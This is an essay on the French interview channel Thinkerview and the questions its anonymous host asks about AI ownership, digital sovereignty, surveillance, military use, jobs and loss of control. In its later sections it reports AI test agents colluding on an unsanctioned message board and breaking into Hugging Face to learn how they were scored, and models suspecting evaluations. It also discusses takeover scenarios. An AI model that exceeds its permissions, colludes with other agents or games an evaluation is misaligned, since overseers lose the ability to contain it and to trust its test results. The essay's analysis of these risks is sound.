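# The questions Sky of Thinkerview asks about AI: risk, power and control

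## Thinkerview, Sky and the form of the interviews

Thinkerview is a French internet channel that broadcasts long interviews, live and unedited, on YouTube and several other platforms. A single interviewer, who goes by the pseudonym Sky, leads them, and viewers hear him but never see him. His guests include politicians, physicists, bankers, former spies, journalists and activists, and they discuss subjects such as energy, finance, espionage and the press. The interviews have covered artificial intelligence since at least November 2017.

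Anything a programme like this adds to the argument about AI comes mostly from its questions, and the format of the interviews matters. A question asked live, late in the second hour, by someone the audience cannot identify works differently from one asked on the evening news.

### History, audience and funding

Accounts differ on whether Thinkerview began in late 2012 or in 2013, and both may be right. The YouTube channel appeared at the end of 2012, while Movie Browser's *Thinkerview*, a catalogue entry that draws on the television database TMDB, dates the first interview to 30 January 2013. Another catalogue page, also titled *Thinkerview*, lists ten interviews in 2013, eight in 2014 and only 26 in 2017. The count rose to 56 in 2018, then fell to 53 in 2019 and to between 31 and 35 in each year from 2020 to 2024. Such catalogues can miss an interview or two, but the jump in 2018 is far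 too big to be explained by omissions.

The usual explanation for the channel's rise is the Yellow Vest movement, which started as a protest against fuel taxes and grew into a campaign for democratic reform. The reporter Zak Vescera gives this account in *Searching for Sky*, a 2023 essay on the channel's ethics. The movement drew supporters from both political extremes, and Thinkerview appealed to them. Some of the movement's figures appeared as guests, including François Boulo, one of its spokesmen, who said on the programme that the channel went some way towards the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's dream of opening education and information to everyone. Vescera cites figures from Le Monde showing that the channel grew from 200,000 to 310,000 subscribers in a year.

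The first Yellow Vest protests took place in mid-November 2018, so Thinkerview must already have done most of that year's 56 interviews when the protesters found it. By 2023 the channel had more than 1.1 million subscribers, about seven in ten of whom arrived after the surge that Le Monde measured, so the protesters did not supply most of its audience. Vescera connects the channel's appeal with a longer-standing distrust of the press. In a 2019 Pew survey, 28% of French adults called the media "very important" to the functioning of democracy, the lowest share in the eight European countries that Pew compared.

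In spring 2026 the audio version alone had 404 episodes. Rephonic's *Thinkerview*, an entry in a podcast database, describes the show as weekly and ranks it 77th among all podcasts on Spotify in France and 103rd on Apple's French chart. Those rankings don't count YouTube viewers. Guests have included Jean-Luc Mélenchon, then the leader of the left-wing party La France Insoumise, during his last presidential campaign, and more recently Juan Branco, whom the episode list describes as a presidential candidate for 2027.

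The channel states that donations are its only regular income. The Thinkerview website calls the team volunteers and sends supporters to Tipeee, a French donation platform. It also quotes Marc Ullmann, who described the group as independent and most think tanks as subservient to parties or private interests. Vescera found one exception to donations in the public records, a grant of €50,000 from France's national cultural service. The grant is public money, but it does not make the channel dependent on the state, and it is consistent with the channel's statement, which covers only regular income.

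### How an interview runs

The team announces the guest, date and time of each interview in advance. The guest sits alone in a plain grey chair, and the camera stays on them while Sky asks questions from off screen. The interview goes out live, and the full, unedited recording stays online as video and as a podcast. A Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy it for non-commercial use if they link to the complete original, so viewers of a clip can find the full interview.

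Vescera puts the average length at about two hours, and recent interviews tend to run longer. TheTVDB's *Season 12* (2018), a page that users of this television database created in 2018 and filled in as the season aired in early 2024, lists ten interviews of between 80 and 182 minutes, with a mean of 138. Some have two guests. TheTVDB's *Énergie, face cachée de la monnaie* (2025) lists another interview with two guests, a 160-minute conversation with entrepreneurs about energy as the hidden face of money. The interview with Mélenchon lasted nearly five hours and was still going at 1:17 in the morning.

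The interviews are long so that a politician with ten minutes of prepared lines runs out well before the end, and a scientist has time to set out an argument with its qualifications. Whether Sky lets them do so is less clear. Vescera says Sky rarely cuts guests off, except when they start to allude to his identity. But a listener who reviewed the programme on Apple Podcasts' *Thinkerview* page in April 2019 complained that interruptions sometimes made an answer impossible to follow, and a more recent reviewer praised the guests but wished that someone would let them speak. Two complaints are not much evidence against a reporter's general impression, and the listeners may have had other episodes in mind.

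No one checks facts during the broadcast. Since 2018, by Vescera's account, the channel has relied on CaptainFact, a crowd fact-checking tool in which viewers flag statements they think false or misleading. The page for an interview on AI, Thinkerview's *Laurent Alexandre : Intelligence artificielle* (2017), shows how the channel directs people there: a line in capitals under the video tells them to find sources and verify the facts, and a link leads to the same video on CaptainFact. (That interview dates from 2017, so either the tool is older than Vescera thought or the team went back and added the link.)

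People who listen through YouTube, Facebook or Apple Podcasts, where most would come across the programme, do not see CaptainFact's flags. The tool helps viewers who already suspect that a claim is wrong and are willing to check. For everyone else, Sky is the only check on a guest, and critics object that he leaves too much unchallenged.

### The argument over anonymity

Sky seldom speaks to reporters, and when he does he sets conditions: no photographs, nothing that might identify him, no questions about his past.

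People who know Sky defend his use of a pseudonym as hacker custom. *La redécouverte d'un ethos journalistique avec la chaîne YouTube Thinkerview* (2019), an academic study of how the channel wins a loyal audience, describes that audience as a "community of critical hackers", for whom using a handle instead of a name is normal. Fabrice Epelboin, a professor at Sciences Po in Paris, told the magazine Marianne that he had known Sky for years and had never asked for his last name. He called this a typical hacker's habit, a way of keeping other people out of danger. His remark explains very well why friends do not ask, but less well why someone who questions presidential candidates in front of a million subscribers should withhold his name.

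Journalists in France do face some danger. Vescera, who is critical of Sky's anonymity, points out that Reporters Without Borders counted more than 80 journalists as victims of police violence during the Yellow Vest protests, and that President Macron considered powers to block social media during the riots of July 2023. Writers in the French press used pseudonyms to escape reprisals as far back as the Revolution, though Vescera adds that the anonymous papers of the time frequently made up stories for political purposes. But the police violence was against reporters covering street protests, while Sky interviews willing guests indoors.

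Another argument for Sky's anonymity is that keeping the host off screen focuses attention on the guest. Viewers can't take cues from the host's expression, and the programme doesn't become a show about its presenter. This argument has some merit, but it doesn't justify keeping the host's name secret, since radio interviewers are also unseen and are known by name.

The argument against Sky's anonymity is that no one can check his interests. Vescera compares him with the American podcaster Joe Rogan, who has drawn the same complaints about letting outlandish claims go unchallenged. Because people know who Rogan is, they can challenge him in person, find out who pays for his work, and search the public record for affiliations that might influence it. For Sky, they have the channel's own statements, which name an editorial board, and his description of himself as "apolitical". Le Monde called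 his ideology "unclassifiable" in 2019.

Sky's anonymity matters most for the choice of guests. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the channel hosted a spokesman for the Russian state outlet Sputnik and the head of the French branch of Russia Today. Thinkerview's website lists listening to points of view that get little media coverage as one of its aims. That could explain both invitations, but so could sympathy with Moscow. Viewers cannot tell which it was, but if the interviewer were a named journalist, they could at least start looking into it.

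The recordings of the interviews are complete, so anyone can hear what Sky asked, how he put it, and what he let pass. His anonymity therefore hides little from the audience about the interviews themselves, but it hides a good deal more about everything that happens before the camera starts.

### The interviews on AI

Two interviews with AI in their titles have a confirmed guest and date. The first was with Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur who writes about AI. The second was with Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament who was then preparing a report on AI for the French government. TheTVDB's *Cédric Villani : Intelligence artificielle perspectives futures* (2020) gives a running time of 79 minutes, short by the channel's later standards.

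| Guest | Date | Live from | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurent Alexandre | 8 November 2017 | 10:30 | *Intelligence artificielle* |
| Cédric Villani | 5 December 2017 | 19:15 | *Intelligence artificielle perspectives futures* |

The table very probably omits interviews that discuss AI without naming it in their titles, since the channel has some 400 interviews and its website has a section for the internet and technology. These two conversations took place 27 days apart, five years before ChatGPT, so they are a narrow base for any claim about what Sky habitually asks.

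### What a question takes for granted

All ten titles from early 2024 end in a question mark. The one for 31 January, when the guest was the financier Bertrand Badré, reads "La Finance peut-elle arrêter de ruiner la planète ?" ("Can finance stop ruining the planet?"). Whether Badré answered yes or no, he would have granted that finance is ruining the planet now. Philosophers and linguists call this kind of assumption, which remains in place whichever answer is given, the question's presupposition. To avoid granting it, a guest has to refuse the question and dispute the premise first. That looks like evasion on a short news programme, but a guest with two hours has time to do it.

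An interviewer can ask such a question without asserting what it presupposes. Someone who asserts that finance is ruining the planet has to give evidence and can turn out to be wrong. An interviewer may ask Badré the question because he believes the premise, or because Badré's critics believe it and Badré ought to have a reply. He may also be passing on a viewer's question, since the channel presents itself as the work of a community that proposes some of the questions. Thinkerview's first stated aim is to test ideas by finding their flaws and limits, and anyone who does that seriously will spend part of each interview arguing for positions he does not hold.

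The wording of a question is poor evidence of what Sky thinks, though it is a good indication of where the conversation started. A 2019 reviewer on Apple Podcasts would have disagreed, at least partly, because they felt that the interviewer's own way of thinking showed too often in how he phrased his questions and in the personal comments he added to the answers. Those comments are better evidence of Sky's views because they are assertions, and it is fair to hold him to them.

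An interviewer's presuppositions also affect how well he does the job. Croce (2025), in *Expert Interviews, Good Questioning, and the Epistemic Duties of Journalism*, argues that anyone who mediates between an expert and an audience has a duty to ask good questions, because expert testimony can leave an audience worse informed as well as better informed. One approach Croce examines would limit the interviewer to checking the expert's qualifications. That would not help an audience much with the future of AI, because highly qualified people contradict one another about it. The interviewer has to examine the premises behind the experts' claims and behind his own questions.

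### Two meanings of "control", and a third in French

People can discuss the question "Who controls AI?" without noticing that they mean different things by it. It can be about who owns AI systems, directs them, or can cut other people off from them. It can also be about whether anyone is able to correct or stop an AI system at all. A company that owns a model outright, runs it on its own machines and decides who may use it has complete control in the first sense. If the model then starts to act in ways that the company's engineers can neither correct nor halt, the company has lost control in the second sense, even though it still owns the model.

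The two senses also call for different remedies. A French minister who worries about power will want French data centres, or a law that binds foreign suppliers. Neither would help if nobody can stop the system, wherever it runs. Asking "who will control AI?" also presupposes that somebody will, which a person worried about loss of control doubts.

The French verb "contrôler" can mean to command or master, as in English, but it very often means to check or inspect. It comes from "contre-rôle", a duplicate register that clerks kept to verify the original. A "contrôleur" on a train, for example, checks tickets. "Qui contrôle l'IA ?" can therefore be a question about who examines AI systems and whether they comply with the rules. An inspector may do that thoroughly without owning any chips or being able to switch a model off. The usual English translation, "Who controls AI?", loses this reading.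 A guest who answers by talking about auditors and regulators may be avoiding a question about power, or may have understood "contrôle" to mean inspection.

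## Who holds power over AI: ownership, foreign platforms, surveillance and war

The French debate about power over AI covers four questions: who owns and directs the systems, how far France depends on American and Chinese platforms, whom the authorities use AI to watch, and who uses it in war. Thinkerview publishes its interview with Laurent Alexandre as a recording without a transcript, so this section gives the questions in general form, not in Sky's words. The answers come from magazines, books and parliamentary hearings.

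### Who owns and directs AI

An AI system has several layers, often with different owners. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google fill data centres with those chips and rent out time on them. A developer trains a model there, and other firms build products on it. The developer decides how the model behaves and who may use it, but the model often runs on someone else's machines.

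A developer can also give most of that power away. If it publishes a model's parameters, as the makers of open-weight models do, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove its restrictions. The developer can't recall the copies, even if it still holds the copyright.

Alexandre was gloomy about Europe's place in AI. In an interview published in *The Geopolitics of AI and Robotics* (Miailhe, 2018) about two months after his appearance on Thinkerview, he judged Europeans harshly for having fallen behind. His reason, according to Technologist's undated profile *We'll be thankful for all the progress in healthcare*, was that Europe lacks the databases to build AI that could compete with American and Chinese systems. He predicted that Europeans would be "useful idiots for artificial intelligence".

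His conclusion has held up better than his reason for it. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. But Mistral AI, which three French researchers founded in Paris in 2023, released a capable open-weight model within months, without a stock of user data like Google's. Language models learn largely from text that anyone can collect from the web. European developers have instead lacked chips and the money to buy them.

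The point about databases is stronger in medicine, Alexandre's field, where developers need patient records. Yet France, which has one of the largest collections of health records in the world, still relied on an American company for computing. In 2019 the public body that gives researchers access to the records chose Microsoft's cloud to host its platform, and the government has since set out to move it.

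### How far France depends on American and Chinese platforms

The French term for the alternative is *souveraineté numérique*, or digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run and govern its digital systems without depending on foreign firms or foreign law. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, in the 2020–21 session, a speaker traced the idea in France to the late 2000s. Interest grew when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US electronic surveillance in 2013. Bernard Benhamou helped found a think tank, the Institut de la Souveraineté Numérique, in 2015, when most people did not know the term, he recalled in Souveraine Tech's *Il est temps de concevoir les prochaines générations de technologies clés* (2022). The interview's headline calls for an end to lamenting Europe's "supposed" lag behind America and China, which is close to the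 opposite of Alexandre's message.

The internet entrepreneur Tariq Krim puts much of the blame on France. *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée* (Krim, 2023) gives three causes of the dependence: the country let its telecoms industry decline, the state ran down its own computing, and French growth came to rely on the services of the big American platforms. If he is right, France could in principle rebuild what it gave up. But with a war in Ukraine, he asks only that France make sure it still has some digital resilience and can draw on local suppliers for it.

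Snowden gave a simpler explanation, that the American giants dominate only because there are no alternatives. When Dardayrol and Mantienne (2019) put this to Benhamou in *Concurrence et numérique*, he replied that it was "true and false". He was right not to accept a single cause, because different causes call for different remedies. The state can pay for a French alternative if none exists, but subsidies for new products won't change much if offices already have alternatives and still buy American out of habit or because all their files are on American systems.

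Those who consider this dependence dangerous argue that few firms hold the chips, data and capital that advanced AI needs, that those firms answer to American or Chinese law, and that French people and public offices rely on them. They conclude that a foreign company or government can cut France off from the AI it uses, watch what the French do with it, or shape it to suit other interests.

The claim about scarce inputs is very strong for chips, fairly strong for capital and weak for text. Souveraine Tech's *Nous avons atteint certaines limites des hyperscalers* explains that the hardware matters so much because graphics processors, which engineers designed for 3D display, turned out to be extraordinarily good at AI, and operators now have to transform their data centres to house them. Open-weight models relieve the shortage of capital, since somebody else has paid for the training. They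 don't relieve the shortage of chips, because a French office that downloads a model still needs chips to run it.

Europe has one strong source of leverage in ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML also became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025. But Europe does not fully control this leverage, because the US government has already pressed the Dutch government into restricting what ASML sells to China.

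The CLOUD Act, an American law passed in 2018, requires American providers to hand over data under a valid order, wherever they store it. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, and added that it had never happened.

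Open weights let users keep their messages from a model's developer. A court can order a company to produce a customer's messages, but the order is useless if the company never received them. If a French hospital runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, with no outside connection, the questions doctors type stay in the hospital. Mistral is another option because it is a French company under French law, though it too needs Nvidia's chips, which remain subject to American export rules.

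How much France relies on these firms is harder to determine. The National Assembly opened an inquiry into the subject, and the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 19* (2026), the record of its hearing with Benhamou on 2 April, gives the committee's full name, which refers to "structural dependencies" and "systemic vulnerabilities" in the digital sector and to the risks for France's independence. The name implies that the committee already assumes the dependence exists and aims to measure the danger.

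The presupposition seems fair for cloud services and office software, since an institution that keeps its records, logins and applications with one supplier may need years to leave. It is less obviously true for AI. Someone who drafts letters with an American chatbot can switch to Mistral's in an afternoon, though the letters will be somewhat worse. Switching is harder for an organisation that has built its procedures around a particular model, as many are now doing.

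One of the three dangers, being cut off, has already happened to a Frenchman. The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, in August 2025, and he later said that American companies had closed his accounts. Those companies would lose one of their largest markets if they did the same to an entire country, so it seems unlikely, but that doesn't justify making no preparations. A speaker in Dailymotion's *Regulation vs. Attractivity*, a recorded panel on the European tech market, raised the fear that Washington would use the platforms as leverage. American executives have promised to resist orders to cut off service, and they may well mean it, but a company that fights an order in court and loses has to obey.

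The power to shape what people do is less visible. A former vice-president of the New York Times told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that even a company of that size considers Google's or Meta's rules more important than those of any particular country, because they affect it more. He argued that any infrastructure can impose rules on its users, and that democratic states usually neutralise this power but have not done so for digital systems. On this account, the platforms' power comes partly from a gap in legislation. The European Union has started to fill that gap. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act.

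Open weights protect users better against being cut off or spied on than against bias built into a model. Training shapes a model's behaviour before anyone downloads it, so several Chinese models evade questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre even when they run on a computer in Lyon. French engineers can retrain a model to remove a bias, but they have to find it first, and a slant in advice about trade or energy would be much harder to spot than a refusal to discuss the massacre.

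The argument therefore holds for chips and foreign cloud services, but it is much weaker for a model that French engineers run on French premises. Complete digital sovereignty is probably out of reach for most nations, as Souveraine Tech's piece on data centres concedes. The piece treats autonomy as a long-term aim.

### Who is watched with AI

The interviewer in that piece spoke of "digital sovereignty, that is to say freedom". That is true only if a state free of foreign suppliers leaves its own citizens free, and a government can also keep out American platforms in order to watch its people better. The speaker at the earlier Assemblée nationale hearing observed that China and Russia have long understood digital sovereignty as sovereignty over information.

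AI changes surveillance mostly by reducing the human labor it requires. A city with thousands of cameras records far more than its staff can view, so most footage goes unwatched unless someone reports a crime. Software can scan every stream at once and alert an officer to the few seconds that match a pattern. Language models do something similar for messages and documents, which analysts once had to read.

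In Politique Internationale's *Du bon usage de la technologie*, the political scientist Asma Mhalla calls this the temptation of low-cost mass surveillance. She uses "Big States" for governments that work closely with the large technology companies and use their tools to pursue power, and she finds the American and Chinese models very similar in this respect. Her comparison works for what the two states buy, but less well for how a supplier can respond, since an American company can sue its government and sometimes win.

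Mhalla's *Cyberpunk* goes further. According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, the book argues that control of society now operates mainly through infrastructure, including AI systems and cloud monopolies, and less through censorship or repression. That is plausible for a country like France, but China plainly combines the two.

The philosopher Éric Sadin attributes surveillance to three causes. Multitudes' *Tous les articles par Sadin Eric*, a page that collects his contributions to the journal, lists them as a sophisticated technical architecture, an unstable world in which states treat data as a strategic resource, and a marketing science that tries to guess what consumers want from the traces they leave. One of his interviews there is titled "Big Brother does not Exist (although He's Everywhere)". If Sadin is right, someone who asks "Who is watching us?" is slightly wrong to assume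 a single watcher. For example, a shop collects data to sell shoes, and the police may later ask for the same data.

France ran its own experiment in AI surveillance without a foreign platform. A law of May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, let the authorities use AI on video from public places to detect eight kinds of event, including abandoned bags, crowd surges and people entering closed areas, but banned facial recognition. Wintics, a French company, supplied the software for the Paris region. Using a French supplier does not help Parisians who object to this kind of monitoring. They are protected by the list of eight events and the ban on facial recognition, both of which parliament can amend.

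The DGSI, France's domestic security service, turned to the American data-analysis firm Palantir after the terrorist attacks of 2015, and in December 2025 it renewed the contract for three years. The French state may therefore be watching people in France with an American company's tools. A French replacement would end the reliance on an American company, but the state could still watch them.

### Who uses AI in war

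Mhalla told Politique Internationale that new technologies are now "dual", meaning both civilian and military. Large language models fit this description well, since an army can use the same model to summarise maintenance reports and to sort intelligence on possible targets, and the two uses look similar from the outside. In 2026 an American supplier tried to influence how the armed forces use AI. The dispute that followed is the best available test of the common assumption that the armed forces decide this themselves.

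Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the military shut a supplier out of its contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that on 13 October the company asked for a new hearing.

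Anthropic had won in a federal court in California, which ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the appeals majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November.

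So the company could refuse and the state could punish it for refusing, but neither could simply direct the other. The government's reasoning is striking from a French point of view because it is the same argument about dependence. The Pentagon did not want to rely on a model that someone else could alter or restrict, even when that someone was an American company subject to American courts. France has at least as much reason to worry about a supplier that answers to Washington.

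The assurances would have done little for the French, because the surveillance limit Anthropic asked for covered only Americans.

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement for access to Mistral's models, which reduces the risk of a foreign veto but does not settle what the models may do. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee had advised against fully autonomous lethal systems, meaning those that could change their own rules of operation and escape human command. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under human control. France set this limit on fully autonomous weapons for itself and can revise it, whereas Anthropic had wanted a limit that its customer could not lift alone.

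## Loss of human control, lost jobs and the worst case

Laurent Alexandre was already well known for talking about AI when he appeared on Thinkerview on 8 November 2017. L'Obs' *10 choses à savoir sur Laurent Alexandre, gourou de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017) profiled him that February, by which time a video of him explaining the AI boom to the French Senate had 1.25 million views on Facebook. Miailhe mentions that he also had a new book out, *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences").

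Alexandre's case is easier to examine in the book than in the recording of what he told Sky. He argued that AI was making intelligence cheap, and that schools were still training children for work that software would soon do for almost nothing. Children would need much better teaching and later, perhaps, some enhancement of their brains. He treated machines overtaking people and people losing their work as one subject, because workers have little left to sell if their intelligence must compete with free software.

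He has since become more precise, which has sometimes weakened his claims. *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast summary of a January 2025 debate, reports his prediction that within a decade human intelligence would amount to a thousandth of AI's. It also cites a gain of one IQ point every 4.5 days, or more than 800 points in ten years. That total would be meaningless because IQ tests rank people against other people, with the average set at 100, and there is nobody to compare with a score of 900. The scale also has no true zero, so a thousandth of an IQ is no more meaningful than a thousandth of a temperature in Celsius.

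By 2026 Alexandre expected AI to overtake almost every human in 2027 or, in a stronger version of the claim, every human. His favourite evidence is mathematics, and he is right that AI has solved hard problems there after some researchers said it never would. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, while nobody can check in the same way whether a manager handled a difficult year sensibly.

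Alexandre also thinks AI could govern better than politicians, but that handing it power would be extremely dangerous. He wants people to forbid it from improving itself without supervision or making decisions without their permission, though such rules only help if people can enforce them.

### Whether AI can escape its makers

The journalist Frédéric Filloux discussed this problem in an interview called *L’IA peut-elle échapper à ses créateurs ?* (2026) ("Can AI escape its creators?"). The title can mean that AI gets away from its creators or that they can't understand it, and Filloux is more worried about the second. He explains that engineers teach a model to avoid certain behaviour by correcting it with thousands of guided questions and answers, watching for trouble and correcting it again, rather than by programming it directly. He compares this to pruning a rose bush. He says that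 engineers have absolutely no idea what happens inside, which is too strong, since researchers can trace some of what a model computes. But they can't yet inspect a large model and certify that it is safe.

A system that nobody fully understands may still do what people tell it to. The case for a loss of control needs three premises:

1. AI systems act on their own over long tasks.
2. They come to exceed human ability, at least in whatever matters for keeping them in check.
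3. The people overseeing them may fail to notice what they are doing, or may notice and be unable to stop it.

If all three hold, a system could do something its makers never wanted and keep doing it. None of them requires the system to be conscious or to dislike anyone.

They don't show that it would do anything terrible, either. To conclude that, one also has to assume that its aims could differ from ours in some important way. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, states this assumption explicitly. His scenario *AI 2027* describes a race between the United States and China that could end in a takeover by AI systems with the wrong aims. Rodriguez, who interviewed him in September 2025, introduces the problem by saying that nobody knows how to specify what values such minds will have.

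A column about ChatGPT by Cédric Villani, Thinkerview's other confirmed guest on AI, offers an objection to the first premise. Villani wrote that an intelligent being actively sets its mind going, whereas ChatGPT is only a sophisticated mathematical formula working from a body of text. That fairly describes a chatbot that waits for a question, but a formula can also act, as an autopilot does when it flies a plane. Developers now run the same kind of formula as ChatGPT in a loop, with tools and a goal, and it often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

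A better objection is that people choose how much autonomy to grant. A company can make an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) stop and ask for approval before each important step. But companies use agents to save staff time, and agents save little if staff have to approve forty steps a day.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works in Paris at Inria, France's computing research institute, disputes the second premise. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science fiction term that is harmless to talk about but very harmful when it dominates public debate. He mainly objects to an argument he attributes to the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. In Jordan's summary, Hinton believes that we have worked out how the brain works, that we can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and that pooling what the copies learn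 would lead to exponential growth and then superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

Jordan is right to scorn the step about the brain, but developers already run thousands of copies of a model at once, so the step about copying doesn't deserve the same scorn. His objection weakens the case for one route to superintelligence, and the second premise doesn't depend on that route, because AI came to prove theorems without anyone first working out how mathematicians' brains do it.

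Laurence Devillers, a professor at Sorbonne University, makes a different complaint, stated in the title of DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025). Jordan agrees about the motive, and he thinks talk of saving humanity gives AI companies a ready excuse when they miss their quarterly targets. Both may well be right about the companies, and their suspicion is a good reason to discount an executive's forecast, but not a proof that outsiders have checked.

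The best reply to the second premise is probably that AI's abilities are uneven, so people can supervise it by using the skills in which they are still stronger. No one knows how long they will keep that advantage. A system doesn't have to be better than us at everything to escape our control, and skill at breaking into computers would help it a lot.

As for the third premise, overseers learn about a model largely by testing it, and a test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it suspects one. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, raises this worry in the article by Storchan (2026), *L’IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?* *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published later by the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in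 an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in the Institute's tests. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour outside one, but it doesn't prove deceit, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

Jordan answers the third premise by arguing that overseers fail because they do their job badly and that they could do it better, though he was talking about a particular case.

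### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on its agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

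Jordan calls this bad engineering. He told Cerf that OpenAI was running "rather stupid experiments" in which it let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go.

Chemical engineers do set off explosions on purpose, in sealed vessels, to measure how violent a gas or dust explosion can be. OpenAI's fault was that its containment failed. METR also found that OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, which contradicts Jordan's claim that it let them do as they pleased. He has a point about encouragement, since a test of hacking skill rewards hacking. He is also right to mock the idea that self-aware agents were looking for a way to destroy humanity. They were looking for information about how they were being scored.

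That motive isn't very reassuring. The agents had no grudge against Hugging Face and attacked it because doing so served a goal that came out of the test. People who worry about loss of control have predicted more or less this for years, though here the scale was small and the damage limited.

The break-in fully supports the first premise. It only partly supports the second, because 700 agents working together can achieve a lot without any one of them being brilliant. On the third, OpenAI's safeguards failed to keep the agents isolated, but people could still shut them down, so this was not a complete loss of control.

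California takes a view close to Jordan's. It sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the state and Jordan are right, the remedy is ordinary engineering, with tighter containment, fewer permissions and someone monitoring the agents. I expect that to work for the agents of 2026, but it gets harder as agents become better than their overseers at finding gaps in the containment.

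### Tasks, posts and occupations

"Will AI take our jobs?" can refer to three different losses. A worker can lose a task, such as drafting routine letters. A firm can cut a post, putting one person out of work. Or a whole occupation can disappear, as lamplighting did. French has a separate word for each (*tâche*, *poste* and *métier*), but a general question about *le travail* is as ambiguous as the English one. People who ask whether machines will replace us usually mean occupations, but most of the evidence they then discuss is about tasks.

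Automating some of the tasks in a job leads to job losses only under some conditions. Suppose a firm has ten accountants and AI takes over 30% of their work. Seven people can now do what ten did, and three may lose their jobs. But if lower prices bring in 43% more business, there is again enough work for ten. Whether jobs survive therefore depends on how much more of the service customers want once the price falls, which AI benchmarks don't measure.

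Automation has rarely eliminated whole occupations. The economist James Bessen examined the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 American census and found that automation had eliminated only one, the elevator operator. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, although Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Radiologists have many tasks besides reading scans.

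Jordan adds that customers have preferences. He says most children don't like sitting in front of a computer and want a human teacher, and he thinks the same goes for doctors. He is probably right about small children, but I am less sure about doctors, since a patient who has waited four months for an appointment may settle for a machine that is available immediately.

Kokotajlo would call this history a poor guide. He told the columnist Ross Douthat that people lose jobs to automation because machines can do the work better, faster and more cheaply. In the past, displaced workers moved to jobs machines couldn't do. If AI systems become better than the best humans at everything, as happens in *AI 2027*, the only jobs left for them will be those that customers want a human to do. The logic is sound if one accepts the premise. He also expects society as a whole to get richer, but the people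 who lost their jobs could still get poorer if the gains go to whoever owns the systems.

So a lot depends on when, or whether, AI gets that good. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives one set of estimates, from a poll of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Forecaster | What happens | When |
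|---|---|---|
| Laurent Alexandre, 2026 | AI overtakes almost every human in intelligence | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2025 | Artificial general intelligence could arrive | By 2029 |
| Median superforecaster, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Median expert, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

Of these forecasters, only Alexandre is known to have been Sky's guest. His forecast and the panel's differ by some twenty years, partly because of the wording. "Top professionals" means the 90th percentile, and the panel had to say when AI would beat them in *every* such occupation, so a single occupation that is hard for AI delays the date. Millions of jobs could disappear long before then. The survey's dates also assume that AI reaches the milestone this century.

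However, the institute polled its panel in April and May, before the run of mathematical results that summer and autumn, so I expect the same people would give earlier dates today. Even so, 2027 looks much too early for anything like the panel's milestone, and Alexandre's version is so vague that he will probably be able to say he was right whatever happens.

### Asking for the worst case

An interviewer who asks a guest for the worst case is asking how bad things could get, not how likely that is. Yampolskiy answers that we are creating something capable of replacing or even destroying us. Numerama's *L’IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l’humanité ?* (2026) goes through five scenarios, including an AI that turns the planet into paper-clip factories and an algorithm that starts a nuclear war. It then suggests that the most credible danger may lie in unemployment, disinformation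 and social division.

It is still reasonable to ask about the worst case, though the value of the question depends on the follow-up. Engineers who design a dam want to know about the worst flood, and a guest who has only hinted at disaster should say what he means.

Alexandre claims that human intelligence will shrink to a thousandth of AI's. An interviewer could test this claim by asking what he is measuring. Asking what happens in twenty years would not test it, because that question takes the claim for granted, and he would very likely answer with a bigger number. It makes better television, though, and it feels tough because the guest has to commit himself to something more extreme.

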